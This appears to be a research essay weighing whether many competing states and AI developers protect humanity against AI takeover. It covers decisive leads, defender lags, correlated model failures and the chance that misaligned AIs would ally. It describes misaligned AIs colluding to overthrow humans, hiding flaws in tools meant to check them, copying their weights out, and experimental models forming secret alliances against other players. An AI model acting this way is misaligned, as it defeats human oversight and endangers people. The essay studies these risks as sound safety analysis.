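Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe the feedback that makes it worse but overlook the resistance that would slow it and the differences between places. English textile workers, for example, smashed machines in 1811–12, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win limits on AI. He expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so disempowerment need not be uniform or global.

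Resistance may well be common, but machine-breaking did not stop the mechanisation of English textiles. Competition also limits what resistance can achieve. If workers in one country win strict rules, those rules slow the country down, and its government will face pressure to repeal them if rival countries carry on.

Whether a state can hold out depends on how much it loses by being the only one not to delegate. In the delegation game, the sole restrainer gets 1, but that payoff might be 2.5 if falling behind did little harm and conquest was unlikely. A state whose rival had delegated would then do better to hold out, because it would get only 2 by following. Each state would still prefer to be the sole delegator, so if both settled on fixed policies, one would delegate and the other would not, and a human-run alternative would survive without any agreement.

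How much a state loses by lagging depends on how much faster AI-run economies grow. Suppose a human-run economy and an AI-run economy start at the same size, and the human-run one grows by 2% a year. If the AI-run economy grows by 5% a year, the human-run one will still be three-quarters of its size after ten years. If the AI-run economy grows by 20% a year, the human-run one will be only a fifth of its size and may struggle to pay for its defence.

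Japan's history illustrates both conditions. Its rulers tightly restricted foreign trade and contact from the 1630s, and for two centuries the sea and distant powers' limited interest in Japan allowed them to keep doing so. In 1853 the United States sent steam warships to demand access, and the following year Japan signed a treaty that opened two ports. The policy lasted until falling behind exposed the country to force. A secure nuclear arsenal might now give some states similar protection, but most states have none.

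The best-shot rule probably gives too hopeful a picture of such holdouts. Every state faces the same competitive pressure, so their fates are not independent, and a state that held out might govern only itself. Kulveit and colleagues compare this position to that of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence over the countries around them.

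A small human-run state could still help everyone else if they copied it. Its results would have to become clear while people in other countries still had the power to change course and enough trained staff to do so. Warning signs might help, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand.

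States could also make it less risky to keep humans in control, even if they did not adopt the same rules for everything. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that each country might insist that its adversaries keep human control of their armed forces. If countries could verify such an agreement, one that kept human judges, officials and managers would still risk becoming poorer than its neighbours, but it would have less reason to fear being conquered by them.

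## Whether rivals could catch up in time

A fast takeover makes fragmentation irrelevant only if the leading AI is too far ahead for any other AI to stop it. If a rival company or state had an AI that was almost as capable and that it could trust, it could use that AI to find intruders, repair software and design vaccines. Having several centres of power would then be a real defence. Whether a rival could do this in time depends on how large a lead is decisive, and on whether leads grow or shrink as AI progress speeds up.

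### How short a decisive lead could be

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a gradual takeoff could still give one project a decisive advantage, starting from military history. He claims that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. No state was ever 30 years ahead of everyone else, but he infers that such a lead would have been decisive. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be just as decisive.

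In Kokotajlo's model, a project can get this far ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, because each project can use every published idea as well as the ones it has kept to itself. If the world has published 1,000 ideas, and the leader has kept 100 secret while the runner-up has kept 50, then the leader has the most to work with, although it found only a small share of the total. He also expects leaks and spying to speed up much less than research does. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years than the United States to build its first bomb.

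The historical step is the weakest part of this argument, because sinking an old fleet is much easier than ruling the world. The United States was decades ahead of the Taliban in most military technology, yet after twenty years of war it left Afghanistan under Taliban rule. An AI with its own industry might not have this problem, since it would not need to govern anyone. The lead may also be too short. Kokotajlo imagines a leader whose lead narrows to six months. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as the industrial pace, those six months equal 5 to 50 years at that pace. The lead reaches his 30-year threshold only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

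### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Kokotajlo's later correction concerns a different step. He had assumed that a lead of a few years could last while the lead needed for domination shrank to a few months. But as *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains, a lead measured in years shrinks automatically when everyone speeds up. Suppose the leader has 90 ideas that its rivals lack:

| | Rivals gain 30 ideas a year | Rivals gain 300 ideas a year |
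|---|---|---|
| Time rivals need to gain 90 ideas | 3 years | 3.6 months |
| Unshared ideas needed for a three-year lead | 90 | 900 |

If progress becomes ten times faster, keeping a three-year lead is therefore about as hard as extending it to thirty years at the old pace.

A reader of the correction asked whether the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time. Let H be the number of ideas the leader has kept to itself, N the number that would be decisive, and r the number its rivals gain each year. Then

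lead in years = H ÷ r

lead needed in years = N ÷ r

When r rises, both fall in the same proportion, so the leader has a decisive advantage whenever H is at least N, whatever the value of r. If 90 ideas are decisive, a leader with 90 has just enough at either pace. On this reading, faster progress by itself neither creates nor removes a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo conceded that this might be right, but he had no data to test it.

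The pace of discovery still matters to defenders because it determines how long an advantage lasts. Suppose a lead of 90 ideas is decisive, and the leader is 100 ahead but makes no more discoveries. Rivals who gain 30 ideas a year would end its decisive advantage in four months, or in 12 days if they gain 300 a year. An AI that had to build factories before it could do without people would not finish building them in 12 days.

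A real leader would keep making discoveries, so the outcome depends on how much of its progress comes from its own work. Kokotajlo compares two projects that share nothing to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the time gap stays the same. Similarly, a constant three-month lead amounts to 7.5 ideas when rivals gain 30 a year, 75 when they gain 300, and 750 when they gain 3,000. If a lead of 90 ideas is decisive, an ordinary three-month lead becomes decisive once the pace passes 360 ideas a year.

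If the leader instead gets 90% of its new ideas from published work, most of its acceleration comes from research that speeds up its rivals equally. Its lead in ideas then grows only slightly, while its lead in time shrinks dramatically.

AI that does AI research could move the leader from the second case to the first. Forethought argues that once AI can fully automate this research, software progress could plausibly keep accelerating even without more hardware. If that happened inside one company that published nothing, most of its progress would be its own. Kokotajlo guesses that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably gain a decisive advantage.

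### How far behind a defender could be

In *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, applies the question to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI kills most people with biological weapons in 2030. He objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers in the scenario while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argues that if the world's strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings by then.

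Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases fourfold, rapid testing threefold, and a modest boost to people's immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Someone with measles infects perhaps 15 others in a population without immunity, so the combined 18-fold reduction would bring the average below one and outbreaks would die out. An engineered disease could be worse than measles. But he thinks defences need not be perfect, because an AI that already had a powerful position might not risk an attack that was likely to fail even partly.

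*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) is Kokotajlo's repost of the essay, with replies from him and other researchers. Kokotajlo accepts that a rival with a trustworthy superintelligence could block any particular method of attack. But he worries that a rival six months behind would probably lose anyway, because the stronger AI could think of a method the defender had missed or sabotage the defender's preparations. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader throughout the takeoff. At the pace in *AI 2027*, three months brings as much algorithmic progress as 13 years at the ordinary rate, and six months brings as much as 26 years.

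Tom Davidson replied that six months seems fine, because both a takeover and the rollout of physical infrastructure would take years. Thinking faster does not make concrete set any sooner. But the same delays slow the defender, who is in time only if

lag + time to deploy defences < takeover time

Suppose the defences take two years to build. If the takeover takes three years, a rival can be almost a year behind the leader and still finish them in time. If the takeover takes two years and four months, a rival three months behind would finish in time, but one six months behind would not. If it takes one year, even a rival level with the leader would be too late. Slow construction therefore helps the defender only when the attacker has more to build. That is plausible if the AI needs its own industry before it can attack. But an AI that already had one would need few new buildings to release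 a disease, while the defender might have to fit filters in millions of buildings.

Davidson's argument also requires the rival to stay free to act during those years. Kokotajlo expects the leading company to absorb its competitors or drive them out of business, with the help of politicians its AI has won over. National borders could help, because an American company would find it much harder to absorb a competitor that another government was determined to keep independent. But Kokotajlo points out that even if France's power grid and networks could resist a superintelligent hacker, France would still have to defeat an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies.

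A defender can save time by building its defences before it has a superintelligence, and some defences, such as air filters, already exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that misaligned AI could cause human extinction, doubts that people will prepare this early. He asked why nobody had prepared for chatbot-induced delusions by building an AI to talk people out of them. He also noted that even after Covid-19, governments had not shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous.

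Computer security in autumn 2026 gives his doubt some support. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a controlled test in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from repairs that the browser's developers had written but not yet delivered to users. October also brought so many disclosures of serious software flaws that some people called it "Black October". But Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks the strain on emergency security teams looks like a sign that the system is working, as more people and money go into repairs. Defenders seem to respond strongly once an attack is under way, which would be too late against an AI that needed only one attack.

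### Why at least one rival AI has to be trustworthy

Buterin, Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree about how many months matter, but on all three views this kind of defence works only if somebody has an AI that is both near the frontier and on humanity's side. If every leading AI is misaligned, humans will be asking their attackers to design the filters. The AI researcher Abram Demski pointed out that such AIs could fail to produce the most important defences, or produce poor ones. Davidson suggested asking the AI for the 50 most promising defences, asking human experts for 50 of their own, and treating a good idea missing from the AI's list as a warning. Kokotajlo doubted that a company's staff would ever agree that such an omission proved bad intent.

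Several misaligned AIs also might not keep one another in check. Lukas Finnveden, one of Davidson's co-authors on coups, thinks they would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. One commenter replied that an AI facing a three-way split might do better by siding with humans in exchange for 80% of the gains. Others objected that humans could neither verify nor enforce such a deal with a superintelligence. Davidson thinks humans have some advantage as partners, because they have courts and contracts and because AIs that plot together have already shown that they break promises. Finnveden replied that even if a large enough offer would prevent a takeover, he thinks the chance that humans would make one is below 50%.

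Making an AI trustworthy also takes time, and Kokotajlo expects the extra safety work to set a developer back by more than three months. Suppose the delay is four months, and a careful developer would otherwise be level with a careless leader. If a defender can be six months behind, as Davidson thinks, the careful developer can still protect everyone. If the limit is three months, the safety work delays it too long to do so.

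AI may not reduce that cost as quickly as it speeds up other research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals for which experienced researchers largely agreed on the better one. Claude Fable 5 chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers.

### How far behind rivals are now

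Open-weight models are the easiest rivals to measure. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough chips can run them. They matter for fragmentation because a state with no leading developer of its own could use one to defend itself.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open-weight model's score on a common index. The research group Epoch AI made a similar comparison for January to May 2026 using its own index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, but its result is close to Epoch's. For cybersecurity, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, and Epoch published a separate estimate in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October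 2026).

| Ability | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days | Raschka |
| General | Amazon Ergo (best American) | 177 days | Raschka |
| General | Best available each day | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks | Open models overall | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 (China) | 4–7 months | AISI |
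| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6–7 months | Barry |

Open-weight models thus lag by close to Kokotajlo's limit of three months in general ability and by more than that in cybersecurity, where a defender would need them most. The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and its lag grew by a day every day after that.

If leads in time shrink as progress speeds up, these lags should be falling. They may be falling in cybersecurity, where AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for earlier models. They are not falling in general ability, where Epoch found an average lag of three months for 2023 to October 2025 and four months for early 2026. Meanwhile, progress seems to have sped up a little. Buterin's essay put the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can do at about seven months, and Mozilla now puts it at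 5.5 months for closed models. The evidence is thin, but it fits Kokotajlo's two cars better than a strong wind.

The leader's closest rivals are other closed developers. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that models from Anthropic and OpenAI were tied for first on Epoch's index, and that Google was closer to the frontier than at any time since February. So Kokotajlo's condition, that several American companies are within three months of one another, probably holds for released models today. But all three companies answer to one government, which could merge them or be captured itself, so they are less independent of one another than developers in three different countries would be.

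China is the obvious home for a rival outside American control, but it is short of chips. About 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect the Chinese centre to stay far behind until at least 2028. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

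Chinese models have stayed close despite this, partly by using American technology. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, Chinese companies have used smuggled chips, rented chips abroad and trained their models on the outputs of American ones. In November the US government and American developers moved to block all three, and Parekh expects the American lead to grow to about nine months. Even with an AI that matched the best American one, China could run only about one copy for every seven American copies if computing power is divided 10 to 72. That would seriously handicap China in monitoring networks or designing vaccines.

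### Whether AI research is already widening the lead

A lead of a few months becomes more dangerous if the leader's AI can do the research that extends it. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent ran the experiments for every model. The best human expert on each problem needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37.

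That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. If the trend continued, a developer with a three-month lead would have an AI researcher twice as efficient as its rival's, and a six-month lead would make it four times as efficient. But the models' final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, and at that rate a three-month lead would mean a score only about 15% higher.

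TasteVal also gives the models their problems, so it does not test whether AI can pick problems worth solving. The results were less impressive in a broader test in October, when Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, to see whether they could automate that work. Mantell and Stewart reported that the answer was "not yet". Epoch studies AI but does not build it, so this is only indirect evidence about research at a leading developer.

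AI can therefore already choose experiments well once someone has set the problem, but neither test shows that it can replace the people who decide what to work on. Until it replaces them, much of a leader's progress will come from ideas that rivals can learn by reading about them or by hiring the leader's researchers.

### Why public lags may mislead

These lags all compare publicly available models, but a takeover would more likely begin with an unreleased one. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch notes that leading developers do not always release their best models. If the leader keeps a model to itself for three months before release, a rival that seems three months behind is actually six months behind. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on tests that their developers have not seen, which suggests that public scores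 overstate their ability. Epoch's figure for the lag rises from four months to six if catching up means scoring higher than the closed model, rather than scoring too close to it to tell the two apart.

On the other hand, the second-strongest AI is probably another company's closed model, which is closer to the leader than any open-weight model is, and that company may have unreleased models too.

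A lag in months is also a poor measure of the gap in ability once progress speeds up. The length of tasks that models can complete now doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months, Mozilla's figure, means that closed models can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. If the length doubled every month and the lag stayed the same, the tasks would be about 21 times as long. A defender that is close enough today might then be badly outmatched, even though its lag in months had not grown.

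Sharing research would keep rivals closer in capability. Buterin wants AI technology to spread widely enough to maintain a balance of power, and Kokotajlo agrees with him that hostility to open models is becoming riskier. Kokotajlo has since co-written "AI 2040", a plan discussed on a Lawfare podcast, in which the United States and China are highly transparent about their AI research. But published weights are as useful to rogue agents in a haven as to a government trying to defend itself.

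## Whether separate defenders would fail together

A second AI close behind the leader's protects people only if it has not gone wrong in the same way. The same is true of states. The calculations that favour fragmentation multiply each defender's separate chance of failure, which makes total defeat look very unlikely, but a single shared weakness could defeat all the defenders at once.

### How a shared cause limits the value of extra states

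Suppose a shared cause defeats every state with probability c. If it doesn't, each state falls independently with probability q. The chance that all n states fall is then

c + (1 − c)q^n

The table uses q = 0.5, so each state has an even chance of holding out when no shared cause strikes.

| Number of states | No shared cause | c = 0.05 | c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
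| 5 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Extra states reduce only the second part of the formula. When c is 0.1, going from three states to five lowers the risk of total defeat from 21% to 13%, but going to ten lowers it only to 10%, and a thousand states would do no better. Five states with a c of 0.05 are safer than any number of states with a c of 0.1. Beyond the first few states, efforts to make the world safer should therefore look for what its defenders have in common.

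Organisations in different countries can fail together when they depend on the same software. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, interrupting work at airlines, hospitals and banks on several continents. China largely escaped because few organisations there used CrowdStrike.

Governments can at least find out who supplies their software. It is harder to tell whether AI models from different developers have the same blind spots, or whether AIs in different countries would side with one another against humans.

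### Shared mistakes in models from different developers

If two countries use different companies' AI to look for intruders, an attack that fools one model might still fail against the other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, each question had three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The models agreed 60% of the time. On a second leaderboard, of 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

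After Kim and colleagues controlled for other features, having the same developer raised two models' agreement by only 2 to 7 percentage points. The more accurate two models were, the more often they chose the same wrong answer, even when different companies had built them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. If this trend continues, the most capable defenders will also be the most likely to make the same mistakes.

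Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms used randomly chosen models to rank the same applicants, and each firm interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms and independent rankings, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. With real models, about 20% received none, as if c were 0.2. Some of those applicants were surely unsuitable, so shared error can't account for the whole gap. But as the formula predicts, adding firms eventually stopped reducing the share who received none.

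A government might ask its own AI to inspect a foreign one. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges give higher marks to models that make mistakes similar to their own, even after accounting for the models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). The government's AI would therefore be most likely to miss the faults it shares with the foreign AI.

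The evidence from open-ended answers is weaker. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different models' answers to requests such as "Write a metaphor involving time" have an average similarity of 71% to 82%. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) extends the finding to 13 languages, which suggests that a country gains little independence just by using AI in its own language. But *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that any two answers to the same request will look somewhat alike. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% counted as similar under the original threshold.

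Wrong answers can mislead too, because every model may pick the same tempting wrong option. Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, a study of 38 models on ten sets of test questions. They first estimated how different two models were by compressing their answers to unrelated prompts. Two texts share many patterns if compressing them together takes much less space than compressing them separately. The most similar pairs of models scored 0.167 for shared failure, where zero is the level expected by chance, and the most different pairs scored 0.086, or 48% less.

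A government could use such a test to choose AI systems that are less likely to fail together, without access to their inner workings. But Tieman and Markou did not test whether a group of models chosen this way would be more reliable, and even the most different pairs failed together more often than they would by chance.

None of these studies included an attacker. A clever attacker would search for a question that every defender gets wrong rather than pick one at random, and a single such weakness might be enough. The measured overlap between models may therefore understate c.

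### How many powerful AIs would be on humanity's side

A mistake that the defenders share lets an attacker in, but shared misalignment is worse because the AIs that people rely on for defence would be among the attackers.

*The polarity problem* tentatively concludes that several superintelligences would be safer than one, even though long wars between them could kill human bystanders. In its example, each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values. If one defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome, but if many survive, about a tenth of them will advocate for humanity. People might also keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do in international politics.

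The argument depends on whether the AIs' chances of being aligned are independent. Suppose there are 20 powerful AIs, and each has a 10% chance of being aligned. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one is aligned is 88%. If the AIs are either all aligned or all misaligned, that chance is 10%, the same as with a single AI. The expected number of aligned AIs is two in both cases.

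There are good reasons to expect that separate defenders would nearly all fail or nearly all hold. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's repost of Buterin's essay, Abram Demski argued that even hundreds or thousands of leading AI companies would train their systems with similar methods on similar data. He added that an AI trained on another's output can already come to act like it. In *homogeneity vs heterogeneity in ai takeoff scenarios*, Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, expects that whether the first advanced AI is aligned will be highly correlated with whether later ones are. Competition could also be a shared cause of failure. Kokotajlo explained that the Chinese AI in *AI 2027* is misaligned because its developer raced as hard as the American one.

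The correlation is unlikely to be perfect. One company might spend longer on safety, or use a method that its rivals rejected. Someone could also retrain an aligned model to be harmful, which would leave misaligned versions alongside aligned ones. In the example of 20 AIs, suppose there is a 50% chance that a common method decides the result for all of them and a 50% chance that their results are independent. The chance of at least one aligned AI is then about 49%. Having many AIs still helps a great deal in that case, but much less than if their results were certain to be independent, which would make the chance 88%.

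One aligned AI among 20 also might not be enough to stop a takeover. It could decide the outcome if the other 19 fought among themselves, but it would probably lose if they joined forces.

### Whether misaligned AIs would side with one another

Misaligned AIs might join forces even if they wanted different things. Lukas Finnveden predicts that they would divide the gains from overthrowing humanity. That prediction is weaker if one of them could get more by siding with humans. But Thane Ruthenis, among others, thinks humans could not enforce a deal with that AI. Ruthenis adds that asking the AI for tools to check its own compliance would not help, because it would supply tools with hidden flaws.

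Ruthenis argues this more fully in *A Common Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying*, which compares humanity to a tribe that tries to play two invading empires off against each other. The empires hate each other more than they dislike the tribe. But their diplomats meet far more often, understand each other better and have more to trade, so when one empire learns of the tribe's offer to the other, it can make the other a better offer. On this view, AIs can cooperate against people without being loyal to one another, as long as they can negotiate with one another faster and more precisely than with humans.

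Ruthenis also describes more speculative ways for superintelligences to cooperate. They might inspect one another's code, then build a joint successor that pursues a weighted mixture of all their aims. They might also reason so similarly that each could predict the others' actions and coordinate without communicating. Humans could not help design the joint successor, because they would not know how to specify their own values precisely or check whether an AI had them. They could not take part in the second kind of cooperation either, because they would not know the superintelligences' shared methods of reasoning.

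History supports both sides. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, rival European powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African state had a seat. But in 1701 the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, made peace with France while keeping their ties to Britain, and for about half a century both empires sought their support. They lost most of their leverage when Britain drove France out of Canada. So a weaker party can play stronger rivals off against each other, but perhaps only while neither rival has won.

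Tom Davidson is more hopeful because the weakest-link rule also applies to the plotters, whose plot fails if any one of them informs on the rest. Suppose five misaligned AIs each have an independent 20% chance of informing. The chance that at least one does is 67%, and with ten AIs it is 89%. But if the AIs reason alike, as Ruthenis expects, they might all inform or all stay silent, and the chance would remain 20% however many there were. Similarity between AIs would therefore harm humans in two ways, by making it less likely that any AI is aligned and less likely that a misaligned one informs on the others.

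The reward an AI informer would require depends on what it wants. An AI that benefits less and less from additional resources might accept a modest reward, and Davidson points out that a few people could offer it without everyone's agreement. Finnveden accepts this but thinks an AI that wanted more might demand a large share of all future resources. He also doubts that a few people could give an AI lasting bargaining power without a government's support, since they could not grant it legal rights that others were unlikely to take away.

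In a divided world, an AI that one government turned away could approach another, so more governments mean more chances of a deal. But a government might use the same opportunity to get a misaligned AI's help against a rival country, which would make the AI stronger without exposing the takeover plot.

People would also have to believe the informer. The accused AIs could accuse it in return, and Finnveden thinks that humans would eventually be unable to judge which side was telling the truth. Davidson can imagine evidence that people would understand, such as an AI trying to copy its weights to outside computers, but he concedes that clever plotters might avoid any plan that left such evidence.

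A commenter in *a common sense argument for mutually misaligned agis* thinks Ruthenis has overlooked partly aligned AIs. These AIs would share some concern for humans, which would give them a natural basis for a coalition, while fully misaligned AIs would want unrelated things.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many AIs care about people to begin with. Ruthenis assumes that none cares about people for their own sake, the commenter assumes that several do to some degree, and *The polarity problem* assumes that about one in ten is aligned. If Ruthenis is right, humans can get help from AIs only by bribing them. If the commenter or the paper is right, some AIs would help without a bribe, which makes a world with several centres of AI power much safer.

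### Experiments on cooperation between rival models

Today's models are much weaker than the AIs in these arguments, but researchers can test whether models from different developers will form secret alliances. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested this with twelve models and two four-player games. In one, players bluff about their cards and challenge one another's bluffs. In the other, they gather apples and clean a shared river. The experimenters offered a model either a private channel to another player or secret strategic hints for the two of them, and told it that this would be unfair to the others. Both the model and the partner it chose could refuse.

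Ten of the twelve models accepted both offers at least 98% of the time. Zeng and Rudzicz ran the actual games with four small models, and models from different developers formed alliances. In the bluffing game, these pairs used the private channel to reveal their cards and promise not to challenge each other. Their average score rose from about 10 points a game to 32.

Refusals blocked many alliances, but one model that refuses can protect the others only if the plotters keep asking it. When GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 accepted the secret hints, they chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their partner at least 95% of the time. Claude refused every invitation, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers and 5% of DeepSeek-R1's led to an alliance. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually chose GPT-4.1, which agreed, and 97% of Gemini's offers led to one.

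The refusals also depended on wording. When the experimenters described the offer without mentioning the unfairness or using adversarial language, Claude accepted the private channel every time and the hints about half the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern. When the offer raised ethical concerns instead, the eight larger models accepted it at most 16% of the time.

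This experiment shows that models from competing companies can secretly cooperate. It is weaker evidence that they would do so against instructions, because they were free to accept the offer. The losers were other AI players, so the results do not show whether the models would join an alliance against humans.

Differences between AIs can make cooperation harder when they cannot communicate privately. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran experiments in which AI sellers repeatedly set prices without talking to one another. Two sellers that both valued long-term profit kept prices 22% above the competitive level.

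| Change to the pair of sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| One cares only about immediate profit | 10% |
| One has less data about past prices | 7% |
| One is a simpler trial-and-error algorithm | 2–8% |
| One is a smaller model | 21% |

Differences in aims, information and design all weakened cooperation, but a difference in size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. A world with one leading AI and several weaker versions of it might therefore get little protection from having several AIs. As the number of sellers grew, prices rose to 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, then fell to 11% above it with four and 3% with five.

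Keppo and colleagues used mainly one developer's model, DeepSeek-R1, so we can infer little from their results about how rival companies' models would treat each other. The attack on Hugging Face has the same limitation, because all the agents belonged to OpenAI. They had the same motive, so they could cooperate without first negotiating over different aims. Agents from rival developers would have to find one another, build some trust and agree on how to divide the gains. The attack is weak evidence about an alliance between American and Chinese AIs, but much better evidence about what could happen if ten governments all relied on agents from one company.

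## Choosing a structure when the threat is unknown

A government that had to choose between a divided world and a united one would not know which mode of takeover to prepare for. It would have to estimate how likely each mode is and how well each structure would resist it.

### From beliefs to a verdict

The figures in this table are invented. In them, a single world authority does better against rogue replication, because it would leave fewer havens. Separate states do better against hidden capture, because a captor would have to take over more governments. The single authority also does slightly better against drift, since it has no foreign rival. Neither structure does well against a fast strike.

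| Takeover mode | Chance that humans keep control: separate states | Chance that humans keep control: single authority |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, decisive strike | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Rogue replication | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Hidden capture | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Competitive drift | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Multiplying each figure by the probability of that mode, then adding the results, gives an overall chance. Suppose someone thinks that a takeover attempt has a 10% chance of being a fast strike, 50% of being rogue replication, 20% of being hidden capture and 20% of being drift. The single authority then wins:

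separate states: (0.1 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.53

single authority: (0.1 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.6) = 0.64

Someone else might give hidden capture the 50% chance and rogue replication only 20%. Separate states then do better, 0.62 to 0.55. These two people could agree on every figure in the table and still prefer opposite structures, because they disagree about which threat is more likely.

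With these figures, separate states win whenever

c > r + d ÷ 3

where c, r and d are the probabilities of hidden capture, rogue replication and drift. If drift has a 20% chance, hidden capture has to be about seven percentage points more likely than replication. Nobody can estimate either probability that precisely, so a person whose estimates are close together should not be confident in either structure.

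Refusing to estimate the probabilities doesn't help much in choosing a structure. If all four modes are equally likely, the single authority wins by only 0.525 to 0.5. A cautious person might instead compare the worst cases, but both structures score 0.2. The most anyone could lose by choosing the wrong one is also the same, at 0.3. These ties come partly from the symmetry of the invented figures, but they show that being cautious isn't enough to decide between the two structures.

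### How the structure changes the threat

The fast strike does not affect which structure is better, because both have the same 0.2 chance of resisting it. If the probability of a fast strike rose from 10% to 90%, the choice of structure would matter less.

This holds only if the structure does not affect how likely a fast strike is, but racing between states could make one more likely. For the person who most fears hidden capture, separate states score 0.62, against 0.55 for the alternative. If racing raised the chance of a fast strike from 10% to 30%, and the other modes became proportionally less likely, the score for separate states would fall to 0.53. The ranking reverses once the chance of a fast strike in the divided world passes 25%.

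Racing could also make every kind of takeover attempt more common. By the same person's figures, humans lose control in 38% of attempts against separate states and 45% of attempts against a single authority. So separate states lose their advantage if division raises the probability of an attempt by more than about 18%, for example from 20% to 24%.

The table also treats both worlds as if they already existed, but a single authority would first have to be created. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay in favour of spreading AI among many actors, warns that rivals might launch a catastrophic attack if they believed one project was about to take over the world. For the person who most fears replication, the single authority's lead of 0.64 to 0.53 would disappear if creating it carried more than a 17% risk of such an attack.

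Division is also easier to reverse than unification. Separate states that found rogue AI spreading could still unite, but a world authority that found signs of its own capture would be unlikely to dissolve. This is a reason to stay divided while the evidence is poor, if the threat develops slowly enough for states to unite in time.

### Separate states that act jointly

States could choose an arrangement between full independence and a world government. They could keep their own armies, courts and AI suppliers, and agree to act together only against a few threats. For example, they might promise to remove AI agents that nobody controls, report an escaped model within a day, and stop selling chips to any state that shelters one.

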